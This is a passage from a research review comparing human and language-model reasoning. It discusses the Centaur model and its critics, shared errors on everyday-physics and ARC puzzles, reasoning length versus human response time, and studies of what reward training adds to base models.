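| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, but its result on logical reasoning is less impressive. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five options. If the experiment kept all five, a model that gave each a probability of 20% would have a loss of 2.32 bits, slightly better than Centaur's.

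Centaur also had an advantage in the comparison with specialised models because it could use a person's earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits, while each specialised model used the same settings for everyone.

A model can predict a person's next choice well from their earlier ones and still fail to behave like a person from start to finish (Musslick, 2025). Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play some games by itself, including one in which players choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. Suppose ship A takes a player to B's usual planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will choose A again, while one who thinks about the routes will choose B. Some people do one, some do the other and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar spread.

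This is better evidence than a correct answer, because the two methods lead to different choices. But a network could learn both patterns of choices without working out any routes. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people playing this game better than Llama's did. As with any probe, this result shows only that the activity contains related information. Centaur may not use that information as people do.

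Another of the researchers' own results shows how little a good fit can reveal about the underlying process. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The researchers found a simple formula that combines two rules of thumb: count the positive ratings and trust the most reliable expert. On a measure where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The formula therefore predicted these choices about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, though the two almost certainly work differently.

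### The case against Centaur

The clearest evidence that Centaur does not do tasks the way people do is its memory. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points to a cause in the model's design. Centaur can reread its entire input, none of which fades, so it has no equivalent of the limits on human working memory. It might learn to predict that people will forget without forgetting anything itself.

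Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. On the four tasks where Centaur had done best, they changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four, although a person following the order would have pressed only J.
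- They removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices. The third test supports this well, because it removed the description of the task and left Centaur little to use except people's choices. The other two tests are weaker evidence. Someone reading the record of each round could often work out the task without instructions. In the test with the false order, the record showed that the participant was not pressing J every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. Centaur also did best on every task when it had the complete original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

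Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not answered the site's questions about this test by the time it published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that the test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the wider programme.

Other critics say that even a perfect fit would explain little. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on games in which it predicted another player's moves. It was right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, which people also find harder to predict. Centaur as trained is therefore better at predicting people, but the same training on artificial players might well have made it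 better at predicting them instead.

Marcel Binz accepted part of this criticism, agreeing in a New York Times interview (Zimmer 2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind. He hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories and show how well a single model can mimic many kinds of behaviour. Centaur can reasonably be used this way even if it doesn't think as people do.

Centaur resembles people at least partly because its creators trained it to copy them. Much of the resemblance already came from ordinary pretraining, since Llama's loss on familiar experiments was only slightly higher than that of the specialised models. Binz and colleagues suggest training new networks from scratch on their data. Comparing such a network with Centaur would show how much of the resemblance depends on pretraining on human text.

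### Soup on the table

Centaur was trained to reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes. Human mistakes are more surprising in models that were asked for the most likely answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. For example, if some soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often answer "warmer".

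People got 71% of the questions right, and Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, got 61%. Across 22 groups of questions, people's accuracy correlated with the strength of the model's preference for the right answer at 0.89.

Wording that should make no difference affected both. People were more accurate about whether a city is still north of someone who turns around than about whether a painting is. 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, and wrote justifications for them, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention.

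The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the separate parts that make up each layer's attention. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in the question, such as north or south, which determines the answer. Others responded mainly to details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. When the researchers switched off the heads that responded to details, Gemma quickly became less like people. Switching off the heads that responded to relations did less harm than switching off heads at random.

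Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same. The intervention is good evidence about Gemma, but some of the lost likeness may come from general damage, because the heads that respond to details tend to be in earlier layers and switching them off also reduced accuracy more. The experiment also can't show what happens in people's minds.

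Still, their case that people match patterns also rests on evidence from human behaviour. Lupyan had found that people who can correctly state the rule for even numbers are slow to recognise 798 as even, and often call it odd. Many who get it right still say it is "less even" than 400. They know a procedure that works for every number, but they don't always use it. If the person who wrote a text was matching patterns, a model that matches the same patterns is closer to sense (d) than one that has learned a sound procedure.

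Models and people could be answering the soup question alike because models learn from human text. Writers rarely mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may reasonably assume that the soup will be heated, and a model could learn this expectation from stories. Simple measures of how common the wording is did not explain the match between models and people, but they are too crude to rule this out. One could test this explanation by warning people and models that some sentences are irrelevant. If the warning removed the mistake in both, the mistake would look more like a habit of reading stories than a failure to understand heat.

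Reward training seems to make models' answers to these questions less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers matched people's less well than those of some weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 also differ from Gemma in many other ways, so a fairer comparison would use the same model before and after reward training. The 46 models include such a pair, OLMo-2 7B before and after its final training stage, which rewarded correct answers.

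### Time to think and length of reasoning

Problems that are hard for people may still be hard for reasoning models, even if the models make fewer mistakes. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared how long people took on problems from seven reasoning tasks with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), the model generated more tokens on problems that took people longer, both within tasks and across them. Five other reasoning models gave similar results. Within the syllogism task, the correlation was 0.43.

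The structure of the problems could explain much of this. A problem that needs six steps takes longer than one that needs two, whoever solves it and however they do the steps. Arthur therefore chose problems with no such visible structure, in which people pick the better explanation of a short story. In one example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is the better explanation.

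Arthur gave 160 of these problems to eight models and to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. For the seven reasoning models, the correlation between the time people took on a problem and the number of tokens the model used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, after allowing for the problem's length. Models and people also made similar errors. People got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

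The best match, with GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in people's times. Random variation in those times limits how well any model could do, but the match reached only 35% of that limit. The shared errors may also have a simpler explanation. People do slightly worse than a coin toss on the problems a model fails, perhaps because some of the official answers are debatable. An ambiguous story could slow down both people and models, even if they reason about it in quite different ways.

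The eighth model, DeepSeek-V3, is the counterpart of DeepSeek-R1 without the reward training for reasoning. When asked to think step by step, it also wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference could be due to chance. Reward training may therefore strengthen the similarity to people, but some similarity seems to exist without it. That similarity may come from human text, because people usually write more about harder problems. The same test on a model that has only been pretrained would help to show this, if it included enough problems to detect a small difference.

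Critics of the 2025 study question whether a correlation shows anything about how the brain and the models work, and whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort. The second doubt is serious because DeepSeek-R1 often keeps writing after its answer can be read from its internal activity.

### Wrong rules on coloured grids

We learn more from a wrong answer when many wrong answers are possible. In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people instead colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

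LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to find the rule behind each wrong answer:

1. Start with a short program that applies the correct rule.
2. Show a language model the program and someone's wrong answer, and ask it to change up to eight lines so that the program gives that answer.
3. Run the new program, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, or comes within a couple of cells on larger grids.

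They also applied the method to correct answers, to see how much it shortens programs even when there is no mistake to explain. In the table, "extra shortening" is the shortening beyond that amount. The figures for people's errors cover more puzzles than the figures for the models' extra shortening, so the comparison is only rough.

| Solver | Right on one attempt | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) |
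|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 |

People and models both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and both often used rules that fitted only some of the examples. Their most common mistake was to base a choice on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both settle for a rule that seems good enough instead of searching for one that fits all the examples.

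The results for GPT-OSS help to identify the source of this likeness. Its three versions are the same network, trained on the same text with the same rewards, but set to write more or less before answering. Its errors became simpler when it reasoned less, which suggests that they come partly from limited search. Any solver that stops early might make them, whether or not it was trained on human text. One could test this by giving the puzzles to a search program that tries simple rules first and has no training on text. If it also chose the rightmost shape, the likeness would come from the puzzles and the limit on searching.

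People and models also differed clearly. The difficulty of the puzzles for people and for models correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models, though some of those model pairs were the same network at different settings. Programs for the models' errors added arithmetic two to three times as often as programs for people's errors did.

A program that reproduces a person's error doesn't establish how the person reasoned. For half of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues' method could explain, at least two different programs produced the same error. When the researchers generated errors with known programs, the method found the original program in only about two-thirds of cases. They say that their method identifies a rule that someone may have applied, not how the person arrived at that rule.

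### The order of the evidence

Changing the order of the examples can reveal more about how people arrive at a rule. Suppose people see numbers from a hidden category one at a time. If the first three are 30, 31 and 33, they tend to guess "numbers around 30" and keep that guess even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they usually settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Both lists contain the same seven numbers, so the structure of the problem alone can't explain the difference. A solver that weighed all the evidence equally would give the same answer to both.

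Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, reproduced it with a language model inside a larger program. The program keeps a limited set of possible rules, uses the language model to revise them after each new example, and gives more weight to rules that fit the evidence and are short to describe. On another task, in which people learn how one list of numbers turns into another, the program closely matched people's accuracy with only five suggestions from the language model for each new example. An ordinary language model did not solve those problems or match people's results. In a game about guessing rules for coloured shapes, more computation eventually made the program less like people.

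These results suggest that a model can learn from human text to propose the kinds of rules people think of. They are weaker evidence that it learns how people revise those rules, because the researchers built the revision procedure themselves. The researchers also chose ordinary language models over ones trained with rewards to reason, so such rewards can't explain why the models resemble people.

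Researchers can also use order effects to study people's reasoning through a rough kind of causal intervention. In the experiment with number categories, having to remember three unrelated numbers during the task made some participants hold on to their early guesses more strongly. The program showed the same change when the researchers reduced its set of possible rules from 70 to 20. If a language model revises its guesses as people do, interfering with its internal record of the alternatives should also make it hold on to its first guess.

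## What does training after prediction add to the reasoning?

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's reasoning came from rewards for correct answers, rather than from predicting human text, by comparing the base model with the same model after reward training.

### Rewards for correct answers

Researchers call reward training reinforcement learning, or RL. One common method works as follows:

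1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, such as 17 + 25.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each solution a score.
4. Training makes every token of a solution with a positive score more probable, and every token of a solution with a negative score less probable.

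If two of eight solutions end in 42, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two correct solutions score 1.73 and the other six score −0.58. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward usually depends only on the final answer. A solution that includes the mistake "carry 0" but still ends in 42 gets the full reward, and training reinforces the mistake with the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that such training should still favour correct steps on average, if correct steps lead to the right answer more often than faulty ones do. This assumption is reasonable for long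 calculations, but it can fail when a model doesn't need its written steps. In one of the maze experiments, reward training raised accuracy while making valid traces rarer.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that pretraining already supplies operations such as checking a result, going back or setting a subgoal, and that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use them. They tested this by trying to make base models reason like their reward-trained versions without changing any parameters:

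1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity.
2. For each kind, they searched for a direction in the base model's activity that would make it write that kind of step.
3. They had the base model write solutions. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, they checked which kind of step the trained model was taking and pushed the base model's activity in the matching direction.

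For four models trained purely by reward, steering the base models closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy, although the researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. On school word problems, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% right by itself and 95.5% with steering, compared with 97.2% for the reward-trained version. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20 to 28% of the gap in the two models tested, and steering in random directions made those models worse.

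The method closed only about 11% of the gap for five models that had learned from written chains of thought. Four of these models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new operations, but they accept that their method may be worse at capturing what these models learned.

The 76% is an average over easy and hard tests. On the two harder problem sets, steering closed only 49 to 60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model did slightly worse on school problems than the 7-billion one, which suggests that it often failed for reasons other than the mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the early gain from reward training to better formatting, and reports a modest gain in reasoning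 after longer training.

Knowing when to use an operation can also be a large part of reasoning. For example, a pupil who can write a carried 1 but doesn't know when to carry has not learned to add.

### A few borrowed words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a model's choices account for the gain from reward training. They had the base model Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, with different amounts of help from its reward-trained version.

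| How the model wrote its solutions | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| base model alone | 10.0% |
| base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| the same, but taking its own most probable token wherever the two models' first choices differed | 14.7% |
| base model, taking the reward-trained model's token at those places | 18.4% |
| reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

The two models' first choices differed at only about 4% of tokens, but the base model recovered about 90% of the gain when it used the reward-trained model's choices at those tokens. The word "Alright", which typically begins the reward-trained model's answers, recovered 35% by itself. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems it solved with that word.

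The other borrowed tokens are harder to interpret, because the reward-trained model may have done difficult work to choose them. In the same way, a weak chess player who got a master's advice at a few critical moments would play much better, even if they couldn't find those moves alone.

If reward training only made good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a method favouring text to which the base model assigns high probability performs about as well as reward training. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method raised Qwen3-4B's score on the competition problems in MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reward training. It gave no consistent gain on AIME.

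### More problems, or the same problems more often?

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether reward training lets models solve new problems.

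In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the reward-trained models did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points when each model had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the reasoning its reward-trained version uses, and that reward training makes this reasoning more frequent but loses some rarer solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts they had.

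Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base models' successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. When they counted only attempts that another model judged to have correct steps, a reward-trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

However, Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand. For 24 of the 25 very hard school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, it had produced at least one correct chain of thought. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 school problems that a model got right only after reward training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the base model's correct answers on school problems.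 It is more plausible for AIME, where Yue and colleagues checked only a few problems by hand. Wen and colleagues' AIME result depends on their judge, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The judge might favour solutions in a similar style, although they also checked its reliability by hand.

### New steps from old parts

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled what pretraining included by pretraining a small model on an artificial language whose rules replace letters with strings and strings with letters. The pretraining text showed replacements one at a time. They then gave the model long strings and rewarded it for reducing each one to the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time.

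The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but after reward training it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The pretraining text contained no merged steps, and the reward didn't depend on whether they were valid, but the model came to use mostly valid ones.

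This is good evidence that reward training can produce a procedure that the model never saw in text. But the length limit matters, because with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved the same problems by its old method. Merged steps also became common only if the pretraining text often contained several reductions in a row. Reductions that were just as frequent but more scattered did not have the same effect.

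The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one element at a time. Before reward training, the model rarely solved any of 160 problems that were too long for that method, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it solved 57 of them with 16 attempts at each.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reward training depends on what the model can already do. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the first digit to the end, and the second adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Doing both in that order turns 17425 into 74251 and then 04251. The table shows how well Qwen3-1.7B combined them.

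| Training before the rewards | Solved in 64 attempts, before rewards | Solved in one attempt, before rewards | Solved in one attempt, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| each operation separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| the same, plus 100 worked combinations | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| the same, plus 300 worked combinations | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model could do each operation perfectly from the start, but without worked examples of combining them, it never produced a success to reward. A few successes can be enough for reward training to work. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, had also learned the operations only separately, and it solved 6 of 2,000 training problems when given 64 attempts at each. Reward training still raised its score on new problems from zero to 47.6%.

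Cai and colleagues used worked solutions in the same way on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions, then trained it further with rewards. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while training with rewards alone lowered it by 0.5.

In both studies, the models learned the missing steps by predicting written solutions, and rewards then made them succeed more reliably. So prediction can still teach reasoning after pretraining. But a program or another model wrote these solutions, which makes it harder to say how much of a finished model's reasoning came from people.

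Qu's account may also help explain other conflicting results. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reward training improved separate mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Reward training helped models handle more numbers than they had practised on and unfamiliar forms of arithmetic expression. Testing Qu's explanation would require measuring how often each model succeeded before training.

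### Carrying on the page and in the network

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Ana's carry at three successive stages of post-training. The developers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage: training on example responses, training on preferred responses, and reward training. Dalton tested all three checkpoints on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on many worked solutions, so the study cannot show what pretraining alone had taught.

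Dalton first probed the example-trained and reward-trained checkpoints for carries. At the end of the question, a probe for the carry into a column was right 71.1% of the time in the example-trained checkpoint and 73.8% in the reward-trained one, compared with 57.3% for always giving the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the written solution, the probes did little or no better than this baseline. Both checkpoints therefore held similar information about the carry, but not much that a simple probe could read.

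Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 2317 + 1425 = 3742, removing the carry from the units should change only the tens digit, giving 3732. One method learned which part of the activity to swap between sums with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the example-trained checkpoint and 12.5% for the reward-trained one. Copying all the activity at the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in 64 cases. Pushing the activity in the direction found by the probe had no measurable effect.

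As with the similar swaps in Llama, these failures don't rule out an internal carry, because it may be spread over more of the network than the swaps covered.

The written solutions differed more. Dalton gave each checkpoint the solutions written by all three, cut off just before the final answer. All three were more accurate with the reward-trained checkpoint's solutions, and given the same solutions, they did about equally well. In a separate test on 100 two- and four-digit sums, the example-trained checkpoint got 89% right with its own solutions and 96% with the reward-trained checkpoint's. The reward-trained checkpoint got 95% with its own and 91% with the other's. Post-training therefore seems to have improved how the model writes solutions more than how it uses them.

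The reward-trained checkpoint's solutions also led to the right answer more often, so the others may have copied a result instead of calculating from the steps. Both checkpoints got at least 98% of these fairly easy sums right when they answered immediately, so they didn't need the steps. But a wrong solution could still mislead them. Dalton gave them incorrect solutions by the example-trained checkpoint for ten sums that both could answer correctly by themselves. The example-trained checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the reward-trained one seven times.

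Dalton tested the written carries more directly by blocking the models' access to two earlier statements, one that works out a carry and one that uses it.

| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Two random statements hidden | Two carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| example-trained | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| preference-trained | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| reward-trained | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

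Hiding only the statement that uses the carry did little more damage than hiding a random one, probably because the carry was still available to the model in the previous statement. Hiding both statements also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so losing the carry doesn't explain the whole drop.

This is still better evidence for carrying in the written text than anyone has found for carrying inside the network. In these models, a written carry seems to affect the answer, as sense (c) of learning the reasoning requires. The example-trained checkpoint seems to depend on written carries about as much as the reward-trained one, so the models probably learned this method before reward training. Reward training may have made them use it more reliably, as Venhoff and colleagues would expect. But each stage used different data, so Dalton cannot attribute the improvement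 to the rewards.

Better writing did not always lead to better results. Among sums the reward-trained checkpoint finished both with and without written steps, writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The example-trained checkpoint's gain was not clearly smaller, and the reward-trained checkpoint often failed to finish six-digit sums.

### Mathematics that nobody had written down

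The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of at least two mathematical results of 2026 that no earlier text contained. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

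By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that if a map made from polynomials has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, meaning that it stretches volume by the same factor near every point, then another polynomial map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

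These results show that models can reason beyond the solutions people have recorded, but not which stage of training made this possible. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reward training only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, those solutions can be new to mathematics. A base model can give some probability to a proof that nobody has written, because it can combine steps from existing proofs. Reward training may also have taught the models to merge or combine steps in ways that pretraining had not, as it did in the artificial language.

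Researchers could investigate where the ability came from by giving the same problem to the model's earlier checkpoints. The Jacobian counterexample suits this test because a program can check each attempt quickly. If the base model found a counterexample within a feasible number of attempts, pretraining would have supplied most of what was needed. If it found none, the result would be harder to interpret, because researchers couldn't tell whether the model would never find one or would find one only once in a trillion attempts.

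The test would also not show whether the models found these results the way a mathematician would. They could have learned the individual steps and a sense of which ones are promising from human proofs, but learned from rewards to search in a way that no person would.
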